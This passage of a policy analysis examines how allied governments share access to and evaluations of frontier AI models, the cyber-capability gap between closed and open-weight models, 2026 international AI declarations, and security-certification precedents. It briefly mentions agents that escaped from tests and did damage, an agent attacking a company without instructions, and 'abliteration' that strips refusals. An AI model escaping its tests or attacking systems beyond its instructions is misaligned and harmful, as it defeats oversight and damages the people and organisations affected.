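But the BSI and the other national cyber agencies do not enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models, so fear of a regulator can't explain why they also had no access. UK AISI had tested Anthropic's models since 2024 and had a large technical staff, which probably helped it get access at least as much as its lack of legal powers did.

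OpenAI's behaviour is also hard to reconcile with the theory. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI approached the European Commission on its own initiative and offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Commission named the AI Office itself as one possible recipient. By then, the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos without result. The two companies faced the same regulator but behaved quite differently. OpenAI made its offer a few months before the Commission's power to impose fines took effect, and it may well have wanted to make a good first impression on a new regulator.

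In late May, Anthropic proposed giving the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to Mythos. The two sides then argued for months over the type and scope of the access, and the American restrictions complicated the talks, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, but Anthropic had by then released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA was not going to get. The choice of ENISA over the AI Office is what one would expect from a company avoiding its regulator, although ENISA also had a more obvious use for a tool that finds software flaws.

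Governments have dealt with this problem in aviation by separating the people who collect information from the people who punish. American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally does not use the reports against them. The EU could likewise let ENISA or an outside institute test models and agree that the AI Office would not base a fine on the results.

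The promise could not be absolute. If testers found that a model could shut down hospitals and the developer planned to release it anyway, the testers would have to tell someone with the power to intervene. Farrell's proposal to combine British expertise with European enforcement has the same difficulty, because developers might treat UK AISI as part of the regulator once it began passing its findings to the AI Office. It would help to agree in advance on a short list of findings that testers must pass on, so that developers know the rest will stay confidential.

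This doesn't make voluntary testing the safer choice for an ally. UK AISI lost access in September even though it had no power to fine anyone.

### Few institutes with much to trade

Governments tend to share sensitive information with partners who can give something back, and few can in this field. The United States has authority over most of the developers, and Britain has the strongest public testing team. Most other institutes have neither advantage.

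Money explains only part of the gap. According to Farrell, the British government pays UK AISI's technical experts twice the normal civil service salary by counting the cost as research and development, and it set up a faster approval process for hiring them. The EU AI Office employs its technology specialists on contracts that it renews each year, for six years at most. It advertised for a lead scientific adviser in late 2024 and had not filled the post by April 2026. An engineer with an offer from a leading AI company would need a strong commitment to public service to choose a job on those terms.

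The price of a test isn't much of an obstacle either. By UK AISI's figures, ten full attempts at The Last Ones with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $850. A small institute is more likely to lack a range, engineers who can bring out a model's full ability, and people who can tell from the logs why a model failed. A copy of The Last Ones would save it months of work, but each extra copy makes the solution more likely to end up in a model's training data.

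If governments shared tests and results only with allies that could return the same, most allies would be left out. Those allies can contribute in other ways. South Korean testers, for example, know which software Korean banks use and can check whether a model's safeguards work as well in Korean as in English. Britain also gains from warning a country that sends nothing back, because attacks cross borders. This is a fair argument for sharing warnings widely, but a weaker one for sharing full test results, because an institute that cannot run a test has to take the result on trust.

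### Models from outside the group

Allied reviews mainly cover closed models from American companies. Many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese developers, who have no reason to submit them to an allied government before release, and anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. If these models soon match the closed ones, a review protects people only briefly.

UK AISI tried to measure this gap in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). It compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with the earlier closed models whose scores they matched, and concluded that the open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind. Its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had found a gap of 6 to 10 months.

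The figure of 4 to 7 months comes from two kinds of test, narrow tasks and cyber ranges. On the 70 narrow tasks, which each test a specific cyber skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released 4 months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one released 5 months earlier. On a range called The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly 7 months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was 7 months older and didn't lead in cyber skill even when it was new. UK AISI has fewer ranges than narrow tasks and regards the range comparison as weaker evidence. It also can't tell whether the open models got stuck because they lacked hacking skill or because they lost track of a long plan.

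The true gap may be a little smaller. The institute did not try especially hard to get the best performance from the open models, as a determined criminal might. Safeguards hindered the tests very little. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, and the testers asked again. But the models that GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro matched all came out before Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that UK AISI had seen. The study gives no basis for predicting how soon an open model will make the same jump.

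UK AISI and CAISI together tested Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July and planned to make downloadable by the 27th. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, a cyber range, while the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3's average is one step higher than the one UK AISI reported in April for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February. But Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten runs, which no model had done before Mythos Preview in April.

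The size of the gap therefore depends a lot on the measure. Kimi K3 was about five months behind by average steps, but only about three months behind if one successful attack is enough. In a different test, models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. The best models managed to run code of their own choosing, the most serious outcome, on about 20 of the 41, while Kimi K3 never did. By that measure, the gap was still open in August, and nobody could say how long it would last.

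American officials knew about this problem but left it out of their framework, which reportedly states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the exemption in August, and Semafor cites Politico's sources as saying that the reviews would cover only American developers' top products. Officials told companies at the time that they might extend the framework to open-weight models, according to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026).

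Extending the voluntary review would not bring in Chinese developers. The review works because companies want to be on good terms with the US government, and a source told Axios that "China doesn't care about that" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Washington has considered other measures, including a rule that American companies could host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Such a rule might protect American companies from a faulty model, but it would not stop a criminal in another country from downloading the same model and using it to attack them.

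A hypothetical timetable shows what an allied review can achieve under these conditions. A developer finishes a closed model on 1 January, American agencies test it for 30 days, trusted partners receive it on 31 January, and the public release follows on 1 April. If a comparable open-weight model comes out 4 to 7 months after the public release, it arrives between 1 August and 1 November. By then, the American agencies have had 7 to 10 months to prepare, the trusted partners have had 6 to 9, and an ally that waited for the public release has had 4 to 7.

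Whether a longer review would give everyone more time depends on how open-weight developers catch up. Trump administration officials accuse Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If open-weight developers depend heavily on distillation, they can't start until they can use the closed model, so postponing its release from April to June would postpone the copy too. If they mostly improve through their own research, the open-weight model still arrives between August and November, and an ally that waited for the release has only 2 to 5 months. UK AISI's study measured the gap but could not show which explanation is right. An ally that cannot be sure would do better to press for early access than for a longer review.

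The short gap also weakens the argument for keeping flaws secret. An intelligence agency might keep a flaw secret because only a closed American model is good enough to find it. But if the gap stays near its present size, criminals will probably have a similarly capable model on their own machines within a year at most. They won't necessarily find the same flaw, since two models with equal scores can succeed at different things. Still, the agency would be leaving its own country's computers exposed to keep an advantage that shrinks every month.

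### Why methods are easier to share than access

In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), the political scientist Stephen Krasner found that states dealing with international communications fought over which agreement to choose. They could see several that would be better than none, but each favoured different states. This differs from the problem economists often use to explain failed cooperation, in which everyone would gain from an agreement but nobody trusts the others to keep it.

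Whether states agreed on common rules depended on who could manage alone. Two radio stations that broadcast on the same frequency drown each other out, so even a powerful state needs its neighbours' cooperation, and states did agree on how to divide up the radio spectrum. No common regime formed for satellite photography, because a state with a satellite can photograph other countries without their help.

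Test methods resemble the radio spectrum, and access to new models resembles satellite photography. In each cell of the table below, the first number is the benefit to the United States and the second is the benefit to an ally. The numbers are invented, and only their ranking matters.

| What the governments are trying to agree on | Both follow the American proposal | Both follow the ally's proposal | No common rule |
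|---|---|---|---|
| How to run and report tests | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Who tests new American models, and when | 4, 1 | 2, 3 | 3, 0 |

Each government would rather use its own test method, perhaps because it has already written the software. But both governments are better off sharing either method than producing results that nobody can compare. They may argue about the details, but the government whose method isn't chosen still has good reason to sign an agreement.

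Access is different because the United States already has the developers and can see their models first, so it gets 3 without any agreement. The ally's proposal, which might be that both governments test at the same time, would give the United States only 2, so Washington will refuse it. The ally will accept the American proposal because 1 is better than 0. If the two governments agree on a common access rule at all, it will probably be that America goes first.

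The two institutes published their joint test of Kimi K3 on 23 July, about six weeks after the Commerce Department barred all foreigners, including British testers, from Anthropic's newest models. Neither government controlled Kimi K3, so the institutes could pool their methods and publish the scores without settling who should see an American model first.

An ally can change the figures in the table by reducing what the United States gains from having no common rule, though it can't make the United States value simultaneous testing more just by asking. Washington relies on allies to maintain some of the software on American networks and to catch flaws that CAISI misses. If it believed it was losing enough of this help, its benefit from having no common rule might fall from 3 to 1. It would then prefer either proposal on access to no agreement, and the ally would have something to bargain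 with.

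## What have allies agreed so far?

Between June and November 2026, governments signed seven notable texts on frontier AI or the industry behind it. None is a treaty, and several contain weaker commitments than the headlines suggested.

| Text | Signatories | Strongest phrase | Legal force | Did the United States sign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 growth statement, Evian, 17 June | G7 leaders, supported by Egypt, Kenya and South Korea | "enhance information sharing and identify best practices" | Political | Yes |
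| Five Eyes statement, 22 June | Heads of six cyber agencies | "we must act swiftly to remain ahead" | Advice to organisations | Yes |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September | Leaders and ministers of 20 countries, and the president of the European Commission | "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation" | Political | No |
| UK–Canada partnership, 13 October | Britain and Canada | "development of interoperable standards" | Political | Bilateral |
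| Paris Declaration, 9 November | Nine countries and nine companies | "publish the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations in a standardized format" | Political | No |
| UK–Norway statement, 12 November | Britain and Norway | "sharing of best practices on AI security, testing, and evaluation" | Expressly none | Bilateral |
| San Francisco Declaration, 15 November | Ten countries | safeguarding sensitive technologies "is a shared endeavor" | Political | Yes |

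### Evian and the Five Eyes

The G7 leaders met at Evian in France from 15 to 17 June, days after the US government barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models. In their statement on growth, they asked a cyber expert group, which deals mainly with the financial system, to share more information about frontier models. They also encouraged more dialogue between cybersecurity agencies. The leaders did not mention testing models before release.

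In *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron* (Macron, 2026), the French president claimed much more, saying that the leaders had agreed to build a platform through which democracies would set common standards and share what they learned about cyber risks. Ministers were to finish the work in September. But none of the nine statements he listed as adopted by the leaders was devoted to frontier AI. A Canadian minister convened "like-minded ministers" on 18 September, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), but it is unclear whether this was the meeting Macron meant.

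The leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries or their companies access to advanced American models for cyberdefence, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. RUSI's account says European leaders did not discuss the June ban with Trump and the company heads, which is hard to reconcile with the Reuters report unless they talked about access without raising the ban. Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports that Macron expected progress within weeks and argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared Washington could shut it off at any moment. The ban ended on 30 June, but the White House's September request to withhold models from UK AISI suggests that the allies had not secured a rule on access.

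At Evian, G7 leaders wrote only that policymaking "benefits from" "common standards in assessments methodologies" for AI models. The phrase appears in their call on protecting children online, which limits the purpose of the standards to judging the "impact on minors' safety". *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) makes this look like an agreement on model testing by stating that leaders unanimously agreed to the standards.

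The Five Eyes statement followed on 22 June. In it, the heads of the Five Eyes agencies urge company boards and executives to install security updates faster, replace unsupported systems, limit who can reach critical systems and rehearse for a breach. They call their partnership "deep and transparent" but don't commit to sharing models, test results or thresholds. The head of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate signed the statement, but it doesn't mention the American review in which his agency has a large part.

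### The Call for Control

Norway and Finland led the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, released during the UN General Assembly. The list from the President of the Republic of Finland has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, since both Finland's president and prime minister signed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later, perhaps by counting Finland twice. Neither list includes the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India.

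The leaders' demand for mandatory testing drew the most attention. They call on companies to develop safety protocols "including mandatory pre-deployment testing", but don't say who would make the testing mandatory or what would happen to a company that skipped it. Leaders could sign this without committing to legislate. They ask governments only to develop and coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and help countries in every region get trusted evaluations.

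The leaders want qualified evaluators to have enough access to assess the risks. They don't specify whether a government institute would qualify or whether every signatory could send an evaluator. Their text is also the only one of the seven to mention capability thresholds. They suggest that a future international institution could bring states together when a model crosses a threshold, but they don't propose a level or a way to measure it.

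The leaders also write that AI must be developed and used in line with international law. This is the closest any of the seven texts comes to a shared limit on what states may do, and it adds no duty that they didn't already have. An intelligence service that keeps a software flaw secret would not obviously be breaking international law.

### What the Paris signatories promised

The Paris Declaration is the most detailed of the seven texts and the only one that AI companies signed. According to the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the government signatories are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The company signatories are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. An early report, BetaKit's *Government of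 Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, counted six governments and ten companies, omitting the United Kingdom and Japan, two of the governments with the most to contribute to testing.

The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They want common standards, tools and methods that keep pace with the models, particularly for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control over AI systems. They think the Network could help make methods and results more comparable, so they can start from its existing guidance. But they set no deadline for the framework and don't name anyone to write it.

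They also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. This is the firmest promise in the seven texts about what governments will do with test results. A useful format would record the test settings that can change a result, such as the number of tokens allowed and the state of the safeguards. If a French and a Japanese result differed because the French testers had allowed ten times as many tokens, a reader could then see that.

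The promise covers only "non-sensitive" findings, and each government decides what is sensitive. A government could classify everything about cyberattacks, publish only its tests of translation errors, and still technically keep the promise. The promise also applies only to findings after an evaluation, so it wouldn't entitle an ally to be present during the test.

Signatories also commit to ensuring "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. In France, Finland and the Netherlands, this seems to mean the EU's AI Act. Britain has no binding standard for frontier models. The word "recognised" could be useful, though, because it would let a country adopt another's standard without writing its own.

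### What the companies promised

It makes sense for developers to sign, because the unreleased models that governments promise allies access to usually belong to companies. Anthropic and OpenAI built most of the models behind the disputes of 2026. Synthesia, which makes AI-generated videos, and Hugging Face, which hosts other people's models, have much less to share. Google, Meta and xAI are not on the official list.

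The developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They will also install ways to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. This is a sensible response to the agents that escaped from tests and did damage before any public release.

Their promise on outside testing is much weaker. They will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The passage doesn't mention testing before release.

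Suppose OpenAI finishes a model in March 2027 and the White House again asks it to keep the model from UK AISI until American agencies have tested it. OpenAI could agree and still claim to have kept its Paris promise, since its agreement with CAISI is an existing arrangement. It could also cite that promise as a reason to refuse, which it could not do in September. If Washington issued an order, as it did in June, the declaration would not help.

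The governments and companies also acknowledged that open-weight models benefit research but carry the danger of "abliteration", a technique for editing a model's parameters so that it stops refusing requests. They did not agree on any measure against abliteration.

The signatories commit to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems for incidents, but the details are more cautious. They "recognize the value" of classifying incidents in the same way, of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents, including between governments, and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Governments usually write like this when they haven't agreed on a mechanism. Policymakers make a firmer promise to whistleblowers, committing to offer confidential channels through which employees can raise concerns without fear of retaliation.

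### How to tell whether they mean it

The repository will be the easiest commitment to check. If it holds results from two governments for the same model, in the same format, the signatories have started to do what they promised. Links to reports the institutes would have published anyway would show very little. UK AISI's December results for GPT-6.2 Astra are likewise poor evidence that Britain is carrying out the declaration, because the institute was already publishing such results in April.

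A French or Canadian institute could show more convincingly that it takes the promise seriously by publishing a bad result for its own national company, Mistral AI in France or Cohere in Canada. On access, the evidence to look for is an unreleased American model going to an institute that has rarely or never had one, such as a Dutch or Norwegian body.

Alerts will be harder to observe because governments may send them in confidence. At the end of November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee there was evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry, according to Head Topics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control*. If British officials learned which model the attackers used and how they got past its safeguards, the other eight governments would benefit from hearing it quickly. Outsiders might learn of the warning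 only if one of those governments later credited it. The signatories could, however, publish their common scale for classifying incidents without disclosing any incident.

In September, nobody had a shared text to cite against Washington. If Japan now accused Anthropic or the British government of breaking the Paris Declaration, and the accused felt obliged to explain itself, that would also show that the declaration had begun to work as a norm.

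### Britain's agreements with Canada and Norway

Britain has also made bilateral agreements, which are less ambitious but name the bodies that will do the work. Its partnership with Canada renews a 2024 partnership between the two countries' AI institutes, which plan regular exchanges on what frontier models can do and how to test them. The governments will also work on "interoperable standards to enable recognition" of good security practices. This is a step towards mutual recognition, but it covers security practices rather than test results, and neither government has agreed to accept the other's assessment of a model.

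According to the Cabinet Office, the two governments will use "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". Findings too dangerous to put in the Paris repository could therefore still be sent to Ottawa. Testing the same models together would be the most useful step for comparing verdicts, but the governments are only "exploring" that.

Norway isn't in the Five Eyes, and its agreement with Britain is looser. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, ministers "committed to explore" cooperation on testing between UK AISI and AI Norway, involving both countries' cyber agencies. They say the text creates no rights or obligations under international or domestic law, and that cooperation depends on available resources. They also hope to develop and test AI-enabled defence capabilities together. Although some people hope shared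 reviews will lead to restraint, closer cooperation on testing can evidently accompany closer cooperation on military uses.

### What Washington has signed

The San Francisco Declaration came six days after the Paris one, under Pax Silica, an initiative the United States launched in 2025 to secure the supply of chips, minerals, energy and other things AI needs. Its signatories are the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. A News reported that an American official expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign a week later.

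Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the full text, in which the governments agree that protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure is a shared task. The technologies include software that is essential to AI supply chains and whose theft or misuse could threaten the participants' security. This could arguably include a frontier model, in which case the signatories have agreed to help protect it from theft. They haven't agreed to test it, share a threshold or report incidents to one another. The preamble does recognise the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", which an ally could quote the next time Washington withholds a model, though a preamble would only weakly support its case.

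The governments also plan five working groups, including one on security and resilience that could in principle work on testing. They adopted the US government's new term, "super intelligence", and noted in a footnote that for some participants it means artificial intelligence.

The seven texts suggest a pattern in US participation. The United States stayed out of both multilateral texts that deal with mandatory testing or common evaluation, but it led the one on supply chains. Its absence from Britain's agreements with Canada and Norway isn't evidence for or against this pattern.

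The pattern doesn't show that the United States objects to common evaluation in general. It belongs to the Network, helped write its testing guidance, and joined the G7 call on minors, which included approving language about common assessment methods. According to CADE's *G7 ministers back AI openness, synthetic content detection, and child online safety*, G7 members also reaffirmed their support in May for the Hiroshima AI Process, under which developers voluntarily report how they manage risks.

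Objections to testing may not be why some allies have stayed out of international AI agreements. The United States and Britain both refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, a broad text about open, ethical and trustworthy AI. NBC Los Angeles' *U.S. and Britain snub international AI accord in Paris* reports that the United States gave no clear reason, while Britain complained that the text did too little about national security. At another summit a year later, the United States did not sign a non-binding pledge on military AI that called for robust testing, among many other things. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed, and Asia Financial's *China, US Opt Out of Global Pledge on AI Use* attributes some of the hesitation to tensions between the United States and Europe.

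The Trump administration seems willing to sign texts on technical methods, child safety and supply chains, but it avoids broad declarations, including those that invite outsiders to oversee American developers. It had accepted evaluations and outside audits in its own voluntary accord with AI companies six weeks before the Paris Declaration, so it may object more to foreign involvement than to testing. This is a guess based on a few cases.

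The allies have not split into an American camp and a testing camp. Britain and Japan signed the Paris and San Francisco texts within a week, and Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both the Call and the San Francisco text. Norway joined Pax Silica in May, four months before it helped launch the Call, and its trade minister spoke of better access to advanced technology for Norwegian companies, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Trade, Industry and Fisheries' *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* (2026).

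Membership might still make it harder to turn the Call into law. In June, 35 signatories of another Pax Silica statement promised to promote "innovation-friendly" regulation, according to ABC Color's Spanish-language report *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026). MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes this as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. A signatory could argue that mandatory testing is innovation-friendly because people will buy safer products. American officials would probably disagree, but they would have no binding text to enforce. Bean defends the initiative in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* but acknowledges that critics call it non-binding and centred on the United States.

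### Do declarations delay enforcement?

The Berlin group AlgorithmWatch welcomed the Call's aims but considered it a distraction. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argued that governments are losing control of companies, not of a technology, and that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. According to cash.ch, he wants the EU and the American government to enforce existing European legislation and laws against computer attacks, and to make developers liable. He thinks the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would soon end the companies' irresponsible behaviour.

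This criticism is strongest against the EU. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models seven weeks before its president signed the Call, and it can use that power without anyone else's agreement. The criticism is weaker against Canada, Britain and Australia, which have no comparable law on frontier models. Computer-crime laws are also poorly suited to these cases, because they mostly punish people who meant to break in, and a developer whose agent attacked a company without instructions can deny intending it.

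Supporters can reply that common principles come first and national rules follow. Burnham bases this argument on the 2008 financial crisis, when the G20 formed small working groups to agree on principles that each country then implemented. ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026) reports his view that this method "worked". Common evaluation would also help enforcers. If the Commission tried to recall a model, the developer would challenge the test behind the decision, and the Commission could defend that test more easily if Britain and Japan also used it.

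None of the seven texts prevents a government from enforcing its own law in the meantime. Spielkamp's worry would prove justified if officials started citing the unfinished Paris framework as a reason to delay a case. The supporters would have the stronger argument if officials used its methods to bring one.

### Britain's plan for the G20

Burnham announced at the UN on 22 September that AI would be central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He wants G20 members to agree on "a single set of global principles and standards" that would give governments the transparency and access they need to prepare, according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*. He also announced an AI partnership with the United States to protect critical infrastructure. Two days later, news broke that the White House had asked for models to be withheld from Britain's institute.

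On 30 November, UK Prime Minister Burnham set out principles for a G20 compact, including control, transparency and independent verification of how companies develop AI. He conceded that the world couldn't wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027. Smout and Piper report in *UK PM Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* that Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey had called a few days earlier for more international cooperation to test new models.

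A G20 compact would not be an agreement among allies, because the G20 includes China and Russia. Burnham would need both American and Chinese consent, according to Politico's 4 December report, which Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* relays in Greek. One senior figure familiar with the British discussions spoke of assembling something like a coalition of the willing. Few people knew what form the compact would take. Politico's sources expected Burnham to begin with private talks and avoid any substantial move when he took over the presidency from Trump in Miami in December.

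## What does security certification show about accepting another country's tests?

None of the texts that allies signed in 2026 requires a government to accept another government's test of a frontier model. Governments have accepted each other's tests of firewalls, smart cards and other IT products for more than 25 years under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement. Its 36 members include all of the Five Eyes and every country in the Network except Kenya.

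Before the arrangement, each country had its own standards and procedures, which made it expensive for companies to sell abroad, according to *Common Criteria Recognition Agreement (CCRA)*, a summary by FMV, the Swedish defence procurement agency. Governments wanted companies to be able to certify a product once and sell it everywhere.

### How a certificate crosses a border

The Common Criteria are a published catalogue of security requirements. Some describe what a product should do, such as locking a user out after several wrong passwords. Others describe how thoroughly evaluators should check it, on a scale of Evaluation Assurance Levels from EAL1 to EAL7. The levels measure only how thorough the examination is, so a simple device with few protections can earn a high one.

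Suppose a Canadian company wants to sell a firewall to the Japanese government:

1. The company writes a "security target", which sets out the threats the firewall should withstand and the conditions of its use. It may follow a "protection profile", a standard set of requirements for all products of that type.
2. A licensed laboratory, which the company pays, studies the design and tests the firewall.
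3. Canada's certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate.
4. Japan accepts the certificate without repeating the tests.

Common Criteria's website lists 18 countries that issue certificates and another 18, including Britain, Ukraine and Ethiopia, that only accept them. A country that only accepts certificates needs no laboratory, and the issuing countries still benefit from its membership because their companies can use the same certificate in one more market. Allied AI institutes with little to trade might hope for a similar bargain, but an American developer does not need a foreign institute's approval to sell its model in that institute's country.

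Members also check one another's certifiers. For example, SOG-IS's *Mutual Recognition Agreement of Information Technology Security Evaluation Certificates* (2010), a European agreement that uses the same criteria, requires existing members to approve a new certification body unanimously. The body must also go through a "shadow certification", in which experts from other countries follow its work on a real product. At least two qualified members then reassess it, ideally every five years or sooner.

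Under both arrangements, a government can reject another country's certificate when the product will protect classified information. Under the European agreement, the rejection applies only to that use, so Germany could accept a French certificate for a firewall in a tax office and reject it for the same firewall in an intelligence service.

Intelligence agencies helped to set up the worldwide arrangement. The signatories of Common Criteria (2000) include the signals intelligence agencies of Australia, New Zealand and Canada, and the NSA runs the American certification scheme. In September 2013 newspapers reported, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had planted a weakness in an American encryption standard. A year later 26 governments, including France and Germany, signed a revised version of the arrangement with the United States. They may still have trusted American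 certifiers, or thought the certificates covered nothing sensitive enough to dispute. Either way, the NSA's interest in breaking into foreign systems did not stop them from agreeing to recognise American certificates.

### Why members narrowed it in 2014

The original arrangement covered certificates up to EAL4. Companies often wrote their own security targets, so laboratories in two countries could certify two firewalls at the same level after testing them for different things. Higher levels also leave more to the evaluator's judgement, which a foreign government cannot easily check.

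Under the 2014 revision, members have to recognise certificates only up to EAL2, or up to EAL4 if the product follows a "collaborative protection profile". Governments, companies and laboratories write these profiles together and specify the tests. A certificate at EAL5 without such a profile still counts at home, but other members treat it as a lower-level one, according to Common Criteria's *Certified Products*. The members gave up some depth of testing so that a certificate would mean the same thing in every member country.

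They also hoped to save time and money. According to the announcement in Common Criteria's *News and Events*, they wanted "reasonable, comparable, reproducible and cost-effective" results without making companies certify a product several times against slightly different national requirements.

Writing the profiles has been slow. A working group finished the basic requirements for "dedicated security components" in April 2016, and the first full profile came out in September 2020. Another group began work on application software in March 2016 and was still asking for comments on drafts in June 2021. The profiles for encrypting whole hard drives were written faster and were published in February 2015.

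### Europe's smaller circle

European governments reserved deeper recognition for one another. ANSSI, the French cyber agency, reports that SOG-IS members accept certificates up to EAL4 for most products. For smart cards and for hardware in protective casings, such as payment terminals, they recognise French certificates up to EAL7. A certifier must prove extra competence to qualify for these higher levels. According to BSI, Germany's cyber agency, only the German, French, British and Dutch bodies had qualified for smart cards when the agreement took effect.

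The group also agreed on how much effort testers should put into attacking a card. Its shared documents cover attack methods, which certifiers must apply to qualify. The documents also rate an attack by factors such as the time, expertise and equipment it takes. Testers of frontier models need a similar agreement about tokens, tools and prompts. The smart-card laboratories had the advantage of a narrow subject and few manufacturers.

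France and Germany also have an agreement on "fixed-time" certification, in which evaluators examine a product for a set amount of time. Under the text published by ANSSI, each country can keep its own criteria while following a common approach. This may be a better model for AI than the full Common Criteria, because a fixed number of days resembles a fixed token budget. A foreign government would learn what testers found with that much effort, though they may not have found everything.

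The EU has since replaced its members' national schemes with one of its own, the EUCC, set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024). ENISA says certificates could first be issued in February 2025, and the old national schemes stopped issuing new ones by March 2026, according to *One Year of EUCC*, a post by the testing company atsec. Certifiers working at the higher of the scheme's two levels must undergo a peer assessment at least every five years. Assessors visit laboratories and interview the evaluators, and the EU can publish a negative opinion if a certifier does not fix its faults.

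A country outside the EU that wants recognition under this scheme must sign an agreement with the Union. It must also have a public supervisory authority that is independent of the bodies it oversees and can investigate them and punish violations. If the EU set the same conditions for AI testing, neither the United States nor Britain could meet them today, because neither CAISI nor UK AISI has these powers.

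Companies worried that other countries would stop recognizing European certificates. Eurosmart (2023), an industry association, called international recognition "essential for businesses" and asked EU countries to uphold the worldwide arrangement until the EU had an equivalent. The regulation allowed EU countries to continue existing arrangements for a limited period.

### What the certificates are worth

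Companies and governments have long complained about certification's cost, delays and doubtful benefits. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, found that the American scheme had no measures to show whether its evaluations improved security. In 2017 researchers found that widely used Infineon chips, which had passed Common Criteria evaluation at a high level, could generate weak encryption keys. Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 760,000 identity cards that used the chips.

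The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends certified products because they reduce the risk of a breach, but it warns that a certificate is neither an endorsement nor a warranty.

Britain stopped issuing certificates in 2019 but still accepts those of other members. Its National Cyber Security Centre concluded that testing individual products mattered less than good system design and a quick response to threats, and that British companies had little demand for certification, according to Common Criteria. New Zealand also stopped issuing certificates. Singapore left the arrangement in 2015 because it could not staff its programme properly, rejoined a year later as a member that only accepted certificates, and began issuing them in 2019.

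Most of these complaints are about the tests rather than their recognition by other countries, which seems to work. atsec says it has completed more than 238 evaluations under the Swedish, German and Italian schemes, and that 52 of the evaluated products appeared on the American government's list of approved products. The company has an interest in advertising this, but the list is public. American officials therefore accepted European certificates even for products that compete with American ones. Governments can evidently agree to accept each other's tests without first establishing that the tests do much good.

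### Recognition under strain: the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation authorities rely on each other's certification of products whose failures can kill hundreds of people. When Boeing develops an airliner, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies it. The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, then examines selected points instead of repeating all the work, and the FAA does the same for Airbus. The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017, and European approval followed within weeks.

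Two of the aircraft crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both cases a faulty reading from a single sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. A panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities reported in October 2019 that Boeing had not presented MCAS to the FAA as a complete function, and that the agency had not fully understood it. EASA had relied on the FAA's certification, and the FAA had delegated much of that work to Boeing employees.

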